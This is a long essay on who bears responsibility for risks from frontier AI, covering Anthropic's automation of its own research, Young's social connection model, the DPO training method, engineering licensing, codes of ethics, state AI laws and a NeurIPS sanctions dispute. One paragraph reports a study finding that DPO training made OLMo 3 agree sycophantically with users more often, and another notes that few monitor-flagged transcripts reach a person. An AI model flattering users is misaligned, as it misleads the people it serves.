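On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, and its own newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The share sale raised more than $81 billion.

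The signatories agree on much less than their number suggests. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that they include Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development as "Beff Jezos". Nate Soares, who wants an international halt, also signed, as did some people who run AI companies. The weakened pledges are real evidence against Anthropic's claim to be more careful, though the delay the company announced twelve days later is some evidence for it. Anthropic's argument depends on what would happen if it withdrew, but the statement does not address this, and neither side has produced much evidence about it.

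### When the replacement is an AI system

A lab that loses a researcher may no longer need to hire another if AI can do the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model, Claude, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from general instructions while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how automated they were. Claude was rating its own contribution, which is a reason for caution. It rated none of the work as fully autonomous.

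Outside evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

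Automation makes the excuse truer for one person, and it also weakens the reply that everyone could leave together. Suppose that AI systems could do a share s of the work with no people at all. If all 10,000 researchers left, the delay would be

D = T × (1/s − 1)

At 26 per cent, the delay would be a little over three years rather than indefinite. At 90 per cent, it would be six and a half weeks, or less if the lab then ran more copies of the model. Claude still needed supervisors in August, so a joint departure then would have stopped the work. But the researchers who automate these tasks are reducing what any later refusal could achieve, including one by colleagues who had no say in automating them.

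A chemist who takes the job that George turned down has made a choice and can answer for it. When a manager gives a departed researcher's tasks to a model, no one else has to agree to do the work, so more of the responsibility stays with the manager and the remaining supervisors. They see very little of the work directly. For example, Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination and passes about 50 of them to a person.

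## Whether the whole field is responsible or only the frontier labs

If a lab's newest model does serious harm, the managers who oversaw its training will have to answer for it. It is less clear what anyone should expect of people outside the lab, such as the professor who taught those managers or the reviewers who checked the papers they relied on.

The narrow position is that only the few labs that train frontier models are responsible, because they profit from the models and can stop training them. The wide position adds everyone who supplies the labs with ideas, benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), peer reviews, training or graduates. The graded position includes the same people but gives each a share of responsibility based on their power, how much they benefit and what they can do.

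### The social connection model

The best-known basis for the graded position is the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), which is about sweatshops. Young describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among many small factories. Factory owners who broke labour law deserved blame, but many could truthfully say that they made little money and that competitors would undercut them if they paid workers more. If one factory closed, others were likely to open elsewhere.

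Young calls this structural injustice. Many people and companies pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and together they expose large groups to domination or deprivation while others benefit. The usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the liability model, looks for someone whose voluntary and informed action caused the harm. Young kept that model for people who do specific wrongs, and added a social connection model for everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process. It has five features:

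1. Finding one person guilty does not clear the rest. Convicting a factory manager leaves the retailer and its customers with responsibilities of their own.
2. Normal conditions are open to question. The liability model treats harm as a departure from an acceptable background, but low wages and long hours may be the background.
3. The aim is mainly forward-looking. The harm is still going on, so changing the process matters more than punishing people for it.
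4. Responsibility is shared. Each participant personally bears part of it, even though nobody can work out which part of the harm they caused.
5. People can meet the responsibility only by acting together, for example by campaigning for new laws or persuading others to change their practices.

Responsibility is not shared equally. In 2005 Young said a person's share depends partly on their power to influence the process, and left the other factors for later work. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* lists the four she later used: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Privilege means what someone gains from the process, and interest means how much they would gain from changing it. Collective ability means access to a group that can already act together, such as a union or a university. Even victims can have responsibilities under this model, because they have the strongest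 interest in change and often know most about the problem.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies Young's ideas to AI benchmarks. Branford and Kraft argue that the competition for high scores disadvantages small labs and researchers who work on less common languages, although most people who write and use benchmarks mean well. They use the philosopher Maeve McKeown's distinction between three kinds of structural injustice. It is "pure" if it arises from acceptable behaviour and nobody has the power to change it, "avoidable" if powerful people could change it but don't, and "deliberate" if they keep it going for their own gain. Branford and Kraft class the benchmark problem as avoidable. The whole field therefore has some responsibility for it, but rich and influential labs have more.

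Applying the model to dangers from future AI systems extends it beyond harms that are already happening, such as the suffering of sweatshop workers. The extension seems fairly small, because Young's account of shared responsibility also covers the risk of harm.

### Where frontier progress comes from

The case for holding the whole field responsible would be weak if frontier labs made little use of outside work. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the compute.

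Two changes were much more important at the scale of the largest models. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer made training 352 times more efficient, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total factor of 3,360. Because these gains multiply, the two changes' share of the total is

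ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

Google published the transformer, and DeepMind, which had the same parent company, published the better balance between model size and training data in 2022. The two biggest known gains were open to everyone, but they did not come from universities. The estimate of these gains is rough because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights and the figures for large models are extrapolations.

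*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Over the period, methods available to the whole field made training 7.5 times more efficient (about three doublings), while the compute behind the best models grew roughly 5,000-fold (about 12 doublings).

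These results favour the narrow position, since the labs control the compute. But they don't show that the labs could have managed without outside ideas. Backpropagation, for example, explains none of the differences between modern models because nearly all of them use it, but those models wouldn't work without it. Better methods can also make extra compute more useful. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose.

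Universities' role looks larger when measured by number of papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models to academic institutions and 1,425 to companies. But *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) finds that company teams tend to receive more citations and produce more record-setting models. *Who is leading in AI?* identifies 26 innovations that companies helped develop and that were used in the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023, including 14 from Google and five from OpenAI. It leaves out purely academic innovations, such as the widely used Adam optimiser, so its count cannot be used to estimate the universities' share.

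Nobody outside the labs can measure that share today because, according to Stanford HAI, the most capable models are now the least transparent. The labs also use AI for a growing part of their own research, so they probably depend less on new outside ideas than they did at the time of these studies.

### From a Stanford paper to Llama 3

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows how an idea can move from a university into a company's models. Developers who want a chatbot to give better answers often ask people to choose the better of two answers. In early 2023, the standard method was to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. Developers then used reinforcement learning, usually an algorithm called PPO, to train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

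Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The team, based mainly at Stanford, proved that the chatbot's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Let y⁺ be the answer people preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. Let π be the probability that the chatbot now gives an answer, and π₀ the probability it gave before this stage of training. DPO minimises the average of

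L = −ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point. The team tested the method on models with up to six billion weights.

Two months later, Meta, a leading AI company, still used PPO in *Llama 2* (2023), along with rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and training on the best. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published 14 months after the university paper that introduced DPO, reported that Meta had switched to DPO. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

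Meta then relied less on DPO. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes a light DPO stage after reinforcement learning, and Meta's announcement, quoted in *Llama 4*, warned that DPO can "over-constrain the model". But other developers still use it. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it among the three usual ways to refine a language model. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) found that the makers of ten leading image generators had settled on DPO combined with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek.

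DPO can be clearly traced to Meta's Llama 3, but not to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because those companies disclose too little about their training. Meta's use of DPO also doesn't show that Meta needed it. Meta could have continued with PPO at a higher cost, so the Stanford team probably made Llama 3 cheaper and somewhat better, but did not make it possible.

A later problem with DPO shows why control matters as well as contribution. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3, an open model, agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after its DPO stage as before it. Much of this depended on the training data, which included pairs where a large model's answer was automatically labeled better than a small model's. Training on those pairs alone led to more sycophancy than training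 on pairs that another AI model had judged. OLMo's developers chose the data without any input from the inventors of DPO.

### Three people

The positions differ most clearly in what they require of particular people, such as the head of training at a frontier lab, a professor who invented an optimiser that the labs adopted, and a researcher who uses small models to detect crop disease. An optimiser is the method that determines how much to adjust each weight at each step of training.

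| Person | Narrow position | Wide position | Graded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of training | Refuse or stop unsafe training, and answer for the harm it causes | The same, plus a duty to help reform the field | The largest share, including a duty to support rules that would bind rival labs |
| Professor | No special duty | A share of responsibility for what the labs build | Use their reputation and contacts to promote restraint |
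| Crop disease researcher | No special duty | A share, as a member of the field | Very little, perhaps supporting reasonable rules when colleagues propose them |

The head of training can stop a run, though the chief executive can overrule the decision. They might say that stopping would only let a rival overtake the lab, much as factory owners said that higher wages would ruin them. Young took the owners' excuse seriously, but noted that it is also the usual argument for a legal minimum that binds every competitor. A head of training who offers this excuse should therefore support a rule that binds every lab, and still has no excuse for concealing a known danger.

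The professor has far less control. Once the optimiser is public, its inventor cannot stop a lab from using it, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser improved efficiency less than twofold. Giving up optimiser research would also deny cheaper training to people with harmless projects. But a professor whose work the labs use has influence that most researchers lack. The labs may want to hire the professor's students, and conference organisers may listen to the professor's views on publication rules. On the graded position, the professor's duty is to use that influence, and a junior researcher who had invented the same optimiser would have a smaller duty.

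The crop disease researcher might fine-tune a small image model on photographs of cassava leaves. The labs gain almost nothing from this work, and stopping it would hurt farmers without slowing frontier training. The researcher still counts as a participant under the wide position, because they have reviewed papers for the same conferences and perhaps taught students who later joined a lab. These connections seem too weak to support a demanding duty. The narrow position gives a more sensible answer in this case, though it assigns too little responsibility to the professor.

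### Blame without control

Holding the whole field responsible risks blaming people for things they cannot control, and it can help the powerful spread their blame around. If we divided a fixed amount of blame for a disaster equally among the roughly 70,000 authors who submitted papers to AAAI 2026, a head of training among them would bear no more than a crop disease researcher.

A defender can reply that Young was not assigning blame. This reply answers the complaint about the crop disease researcher better than it answers the worry about the labs. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model leads us to play down real guilt, and gives the example of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the Iraq war. A lab's executives might also prefer to discuss everyone's shared duty to improve the field rather than their own decision to release a model.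 Young answered this kind of worry by keeping the liability model alongside her own. In AI, that means investigating what the labs knew and did before asking what the rest of the field owes.

People who help build benchmarks may know little about what they are contributing to. Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write difficult problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI paid for. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians may not have known that they were helping OpenAI, and it would be unfair to hold them as responsible as the people who arranged the secrecy.

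### Graduates and newer companies

The narrow position avoids these problems, but it does not account for where frontier labs get their people. According to MIT Sloan, companies' hiring of AI researchers has risen eightfold since 2006, while the number of university research faculty has stayed roughly flat. Professors cannot decide where their graduates work, but they do decide what those graduates learn about risk. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that a small, closely connected network of people founded and staffed nearly all the leading commercial labs, and that these people are not interchangeable. If so, teachers and colleagues who influenced a few dozen of them may have affected the whole industry.

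The narrow position also overlooks companies that have not yet reached the frontier. *Visual Generation in the New Era* notes that a lab joining the frontier in 2026 can follow a published recipe for training an image generator and no longer has to discover how to do it. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute needed to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers alone, and about 8,000-fold with smaller developers included.

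Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a new method does not close the gap with the richest labs if they benefit from it equally. But a company that remains behind can still do harm, because an ability that was dangerous when only the leaders had it is still dangerous when a follower acquires it. Supporters of the narrow position could respond by assigning duties to any company whose models reach a certain level of ability. They would still have to explain why the people who teach and supply those companies have no duties.

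### Taking part and being able to help

The graded position has a different weakness. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. A legislator who has never done AI research may be able to do more about frontier training than any professor, while the crop disease researcher arguably takes part but can do almost nothing. The four factors are also unweighted, so most people can find someone with more power or privilege and wait for them to act first.

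A better version would give some duty to anyone who could help prevent serious harm without an unreasonable burden, whether or not they had contributed to the danger. Contribution and profit would then help decide who should bear more of the burden. The labs would have to do the most, the professor something, and the crop disease researcher hardly anything.

### What evidence can settle

Parts of this dispute are factual. Researchers could find out how much the labs still depend on published work, how quickly they could replace university graduates and whether a joint refusal by academics would slow them down. The labs' records would help answer the first two questions. Another factual question is whether a lab that stopped would reduce the danger or merely hand the lead to a less careful rival.

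Other parts of the question are moral. No measurement can show whether people have a duty when they contribute to a danger they cannot control, or how much of a career someone should sacrifice to reduce a risk. Even if work outside the labs accounted for 90 per cent of frontier progress, someone who holds only the labs responsible could argue that nobody else can stop a training run. Someone who holds the whole field responsible could argue that nobody should knowingly help to build something dangerous, even if the figure were 1 per cent.

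New evidence should change the minds of the graded position's supporters most, because they assign responsibility by power and ability to act, which are largely matters of fact. If the labs no longer needed new ideas or many graduates from universities, professors would lose much of the influence that gives them a share of the responsibility. They could still advise governments and speak in public, but they would have little to withhold from the labs.

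## No licence to practise and no governing body

Machine learning researchers need no licence, and no body governs their profession. This makes it less clear who owes the public a duty than it is in medicine or structural engineering, which require a licence that a state grants to individuals and can take away.

### What a licence does

In the United States, a doctor has to finish medical school, pass national exams and train under supervision before practising alone. An engineer usually earns a degree, passes an exam on the fundamentals, works for about four years and then passes a second exam in a speciality. The older form of the structural engineering exam took 16 hours, according to *Transition of the PE Structural Exam (SE) to Computer-Based Testing*. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes the engineering exams. ENR reports that NCEES surveys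 civil engineering practitioners about what they need to know and generally revises the civil exam's content every five to seven years.

A licence also brings duties that an employer cannot cancel. Engineers must put public safety first, and a state board can bar them from practice if they don't. In July 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a connection, and nobody had redone the calculation. Several firms had a part in the mistake, but licensing still made somebody answerable for it. Missouri held that the engineers responsible for the structural drawings could not pass their duty on to the steel fabricator, and two of them lost their state licences, although prosecutors brought no criminal charges.

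Machine learning has no licence to practise and no governing body. A person can run training at a frontier lab without passing an exam or joining a register, and if one company dismisses a researcher for recklessness, another can hire them the next day. The comparison with licensed professions is a little unfair, because licences mostly cover practice, not research. Berg needed no licence to splice genes, and the NIH guidelines worked as a condition of funding. But frontier labs also turn their research into products, and no licensed professional has to approve them.

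### The software engineering exam

Texas has allowed only licence holders to call themselves engineers since 1937. In June 1998 the state's licensing board recognised software engineering as a speciality. There was no software exam yet, so applicants could instead offer 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, and endorsements from licensed engineers. By May 2002, 44 people held a current licence in the speciality, according to *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* in Communications of the ACM.

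The Texas board had asked two professional societies to help set standards for an exam. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A year later it left the joint committee working on the subject. *Communications of the ACM* explains that candidates would have had to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software. The ACM also feared that the public would take a licence as an assurance that its holder could build dependable systems, although the field did not know enough to give that assurance. A lawyer and professor of software engineering who had sat on an ACM study panel argued in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* that licensing was "likely to do serious harm to the profession".

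Supporters of licensing carried on without ACM. NCEES approved a software engineering exam after ten licensing boards backed the idea, as C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports. The Texas board helped develop it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Candidates first sat the exam in 2013, but only 81 people took it in five sittings, and NCEES discontinued it after April 2019.

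IEEE-USA, the American arm of a large engineering society, blames part of the failure on the general exam that candidates had to pass first, which many competent software engineers had not studied for. ACM had objected to the same mismatch almost 20 years earlier. But the exam probably failed mainly because hardly anyone needed the licence. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, and companies that bought software rarely asked who had written it. The failure is good evidence that few people will take a difficult test voluntarily, but much weaker evidence about what a compulsory licence would have done.

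### Codes of ethics

ACM does have a code of ethics, last revised in 2018. Under the code, the public good is always the primary consideration, and computing professionals may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders ignore a danger (ACM, 2018). ACM also asks for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, ACM says its makers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. Frontier labs that followed this rule would have to reassess their systems often.

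ACM can enforce its code of ethics only against its members and members of its special interest groups. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and the ACM council can impose one after a hearing only if three quarters of the council agree. In 2021 the council expelled a professor of computer engineering and banned him from publishing with ACM until 2036. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that he had repeatedly corrupted peer review and pressed a student to publish a paper that the student feared contained false results.

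The penalty was severe, but it was for harm to the research process, not to the public. He could still do research and publish it elsewhere. ACM usually keeps such cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever punished a member for building something dangerous.

A code could still work by persuasion. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. All of them imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code.

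The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma. One dilemma was modelled on Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. Twenty-one of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each group had about 50 professionals, so the groups' answers to a dilemma had to differ by roughly 20 percentage points to count as significant, and by more after a correction for testing 11 dilemmas. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with another appeal to conscience. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

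Students may have learned more from the Volkswagen scandal than from the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a profession needs well-known disasters as well as principles. Engineering students still study the Kansas City walkway collapse. PhD students at Stanford's AI laboratory, by contrast, wrote on the lab's blog that nobody had ever explicitly taught them to discuss the ethics of their research.

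### Principles and conference rules

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles that grew out of an invitation-only conference in California. One is that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another is that AI systems that improve themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles, but they include no penalties and create no body to decide whether someone has broken them.

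Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that many of the principles are vague and that the process let the technology's developers set the terms of public debate. The complaint about vagueness is hard to answer, because two labs in a race can both maintain that they are cooperating on safety. Berg's letter was more specific and named particular experiments. In March 2023 the institute cited the principles in an open letter asking labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab agreed. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a proposed resolution, would have expressed the state's support for the principles without requiring anyone to follow them.

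NeurIPS has more influence over researchers, because they want it to accept their papers. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement on the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers, which averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of papers, including a quarter of those on theory, in effect declined to give a statement, which the rules allowed. Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms.

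The longest impact statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. OpenAI had begun offering the model to selected customers about six months before the conference. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) looked for lessons in institutional review boards, which assess research on human subjects. A review board can stop a study before it begins, but authors normally write an impact statement after finishing the work, when it can at most prevent publication.

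NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had wanted more guidance and flexibility. One question on the checklist was whether a paper discussed possible harm to society, but authors could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection. Jessica (2024) notes in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* that by 2023 the question applied only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". This leniency is useful because authors would stop answering frankly if they expected frank answers to count against them. It also means that the checklist mainly records what authors have thought about.

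The 2026 NeurIPS rules are firmer in places. The conference refuses research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal, and asks authors to release models that people could easily misuse only with safeguards. Reviewers can send a paper to an ethics committee, whose members can comment on it but not reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases. If authors break the code of ethics, the conference can also revoke a publication and inform their employers.

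These penalties matter to a student who needs publications to get a job, but much less to a company, which can still sell a model if NeurIPS rejects the paper about it.

### Laws for large developers

Three American states now regulate frontier AI. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A good consumer graphics card would take roughly 30,000 years to perform that many. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the California and New York laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

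| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |

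New York's law also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company it covers. The Illinois audits may matter more, because they would let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did.

These laws bind companies, not the people who work for them. Professors have no duties under them because no university trains models on this scale, and the EU's AI Act also exempts purely scientific research. California's whistleblower rules do affect individuals, but they give certain employees a right to report a danger without requiring them to use it.

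### Arguments for and against a licence

Licensing would let the field impose a penalty that follows a person from one employer to the next. It would also give researchers a reason to refuse an order. After ACM revised its code, a young programmer commented, "Now I know what to tell my boss", according to The Conversation. But a boss can ignore a voluntary code and give the work to someone else. If the law required a licence for the work, any replacement would have the same duty and could also lose their licence. That would make "somebody else would do it" a much weaker excuse, at least within the country that issued the licences.

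Critics worry that licensing would entrench the people and companies already at the top. Senior researchers would probably write the exam, and large labs could pay for their staff to prepare for it. A student who taught themselves from free courses and open-weight models might never get into the field. Licensing would also keep out some of the newcomers most willing to question how the field works.

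It is also unclear what the exam would test. NCEES can revise its civil engineering exams every five to seven years because the core of the subject changes slowly. Meta adopted DPO for one generation of models and relied on it less in the next. An exam on current methods would be out of date before many candidates had sat it. ACM's worry about false assurance also applies even more today, because nobody can guarantee that a frontier model will behave safely. Supporters could reply that doctors hold licences without guaranteeing a cure. An exam could cover known dangers, past accidents and the duty to report problems, which change more slowly than training methods.

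Researchers could also move somewhere that required no licence. Opponents of licensing in Texas predicted that companies would leave the state, but in 2002 a member of the licensing board's advisory committee knew of no evidence that any had. This is weak evidence, because so few people in Texas needed the licence. Machine learning researchers can work for a foreign lab from home, so they could avoid one country's compulsory licence more easily than surgeons could.

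### Licensing people, models or companies

People who argue about "licensing AI" often have different proposals in mind. In May 2023 Altman told American senators that a new agency should license companies to develop AI above a certain level of capability, and be able to withdraw those licences. That October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published an open letter that also called for AI licensing.

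| Who or what needs a licence | Existing example | What it could stop in machine learning | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Doctors | A reckless researcher moving to another lab | Work that AI systems do with little supervision |
| Models | New medicines | The release of a dangerous model | Use inside the company before release |
| Companies | Banks | Large training runs by an unfit company | Small developers who modify open-weight models |

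The three state laws regulate developers without requiring them to apply for permission to operate, so they are not licences of any of these kinds. A company licence would be the easiest to enforce because there are few frontier labs. It would also raise the strongest suspicion of protecting incumbents, particularly when the head of one proposes it.

Licensing everyone in machine learning would burden people such as crop disease researchers for very little gain. It seems more promising to require a licensed person at each frontier lab to approve every large training run and every release, much as an engineer approves structural drawings. Only a few dozen people would need a licence, and a chief executive could not overrule one of them by appointing an unlicensed replacement.

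The scheme would still need a standard for judging those people. Investigators in Kansas City could calculate the load on the hotel's walkways and show that the connections fell well short of the building code's requirements, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a frontier model.

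## International spread and the lack of a single point of control

A licence binds people only in the country that issues it, and machine learning research goes on in many countries. In 1939, a single laboratory in Paris defeated Szilard's plan to withhold fission papers. A similar plan today would need the consent of researchers in at least the United States and China, and probably of their employers and governments.

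### How the field divides between countries

American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). France, Canada and the United Kingdom had one each. Stanford HAI's website now gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database. The full chapter's figures are safer to use because they come from a dated copy of that database (12 February 2026), the same copy used for the total of 95 models. Either pair of figures gives about 1.7 American models for every Chinese one.

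Influential AI papers are now more evenly divided between China and the United States. Between 2021 and 2024, China's number of papers among the 100 most cited rose from 33 to 41, while the American number fell from 64 to 46. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both, and the 2024 ranking may change as newer papers are cited more. The Wire China reports a similar shift at NeurIPS, where in 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

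Chinese and American researchers also work together less than they did. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, found that their joint work on AI peaked in 2019. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. If people learn norms mainly from supervisors and colleagues, a norm adopted in one country now has fewer ways to spread to the other.

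### The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026

On 23 March the Californian foundation that runs NeurIPS published its 2026 conference handbook. In it, the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing organisations under US sanctions (Caixin Global, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026). It had previously barred only organisations on the Specially Designated Nationals list, which the US Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The handbook linked to a search tool that covered many more organisations, including Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference.

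In 2026 the China Computer Federation, a professional society, asked Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, according to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). Chinese universities often consult this list when judging researchers' records, so the threat was serious.

By Thursday the protest had spread. Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore whom the rule did not affect, said she would not review any papers that year. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help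 oversee the reviewing.

On Friday CAST announced that it would no longer pay for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. CAST's *Statement* (2026) adds that it would stop accepting papers from that year's conference as representative achievements in applications for project funding. The NeurIPS organisers withdrew their rule later that day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and apologised for the alarm. Baptista reports for Reuters that the restriction reverted to the original list. Tang counts about 873 Chinese entities still on that list.

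CAST did not reverse its own decision. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair for NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. CAST and other national bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the conferences more competitive.

It is hard to say how many people stayed away. NeurIPS accepted about 50% more papers in 2026 than in 2025, so the boycott did not empty the conference, but that total is not broken down into Chinese papers and others.

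The dispute is imperfect evidence of a conference's authority, since the organisers say they never meant to impose the rule. The rule also excluded people because of their employers, and a safety rule that applied to everyone would probably cause less anger. Still, the organisers needed Chinese papers and reviewers, and they gave way within four days. They must also obey American law, and the current handbook's single line on institutional eligibility refers readers to US State Department guidelines. Chinese researchers might therefore suspect an American motive behind even a sincere NeurIPS rule about dangerous research.

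### Who could stop the work

| Possible point of control | Who holds it | What it reaches | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Organisers, under the law of their home country | Researchers who want publications | Preprints, rival conferences and commercial products |
| Research funding | Mostly governments | University researchers in one country | Companies that raise their own money |
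| Chip supply | Manufacturers, chip designers and their governments | New data centres | Chips already sold, and work that needs few of them |
| Cloud computing | Companies that rent out computing power | Their customers | Developers with their own data centres |
| Export controls | National governments | Companies and technology under their jurisdiction | Foreign rivals, and weights that are already public |
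| International agreements | The governments and companies that sign | The signatories, if they comply | Everyone else |

With one statement, CAST made NeurIPS papers count for less for Chinese applicants, which showed that a funder can act faster than a conference. But funders have much more influence over papers than over frontier models. In 2024 universities produced 68 per cent of AI publications with known author affiliations and companies produced 11 per cent, while companies build nearly all the notable models.

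Governments can also restrict research organisations directly. Neuromatch, an American nonprofit that runs courses in computational science, needed a US Treasury licence to teach people living in Iran. The Treasury refused to renew it in April 2026, Neuromatch (2026) reports. Governments sometimes reverse restrictions, as the Treasury did in 2004 with a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

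### Chips and data centres

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia and AMD design. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. These few companies control the supply of AI hardware more tightly than any journal controlled physics in 1940.

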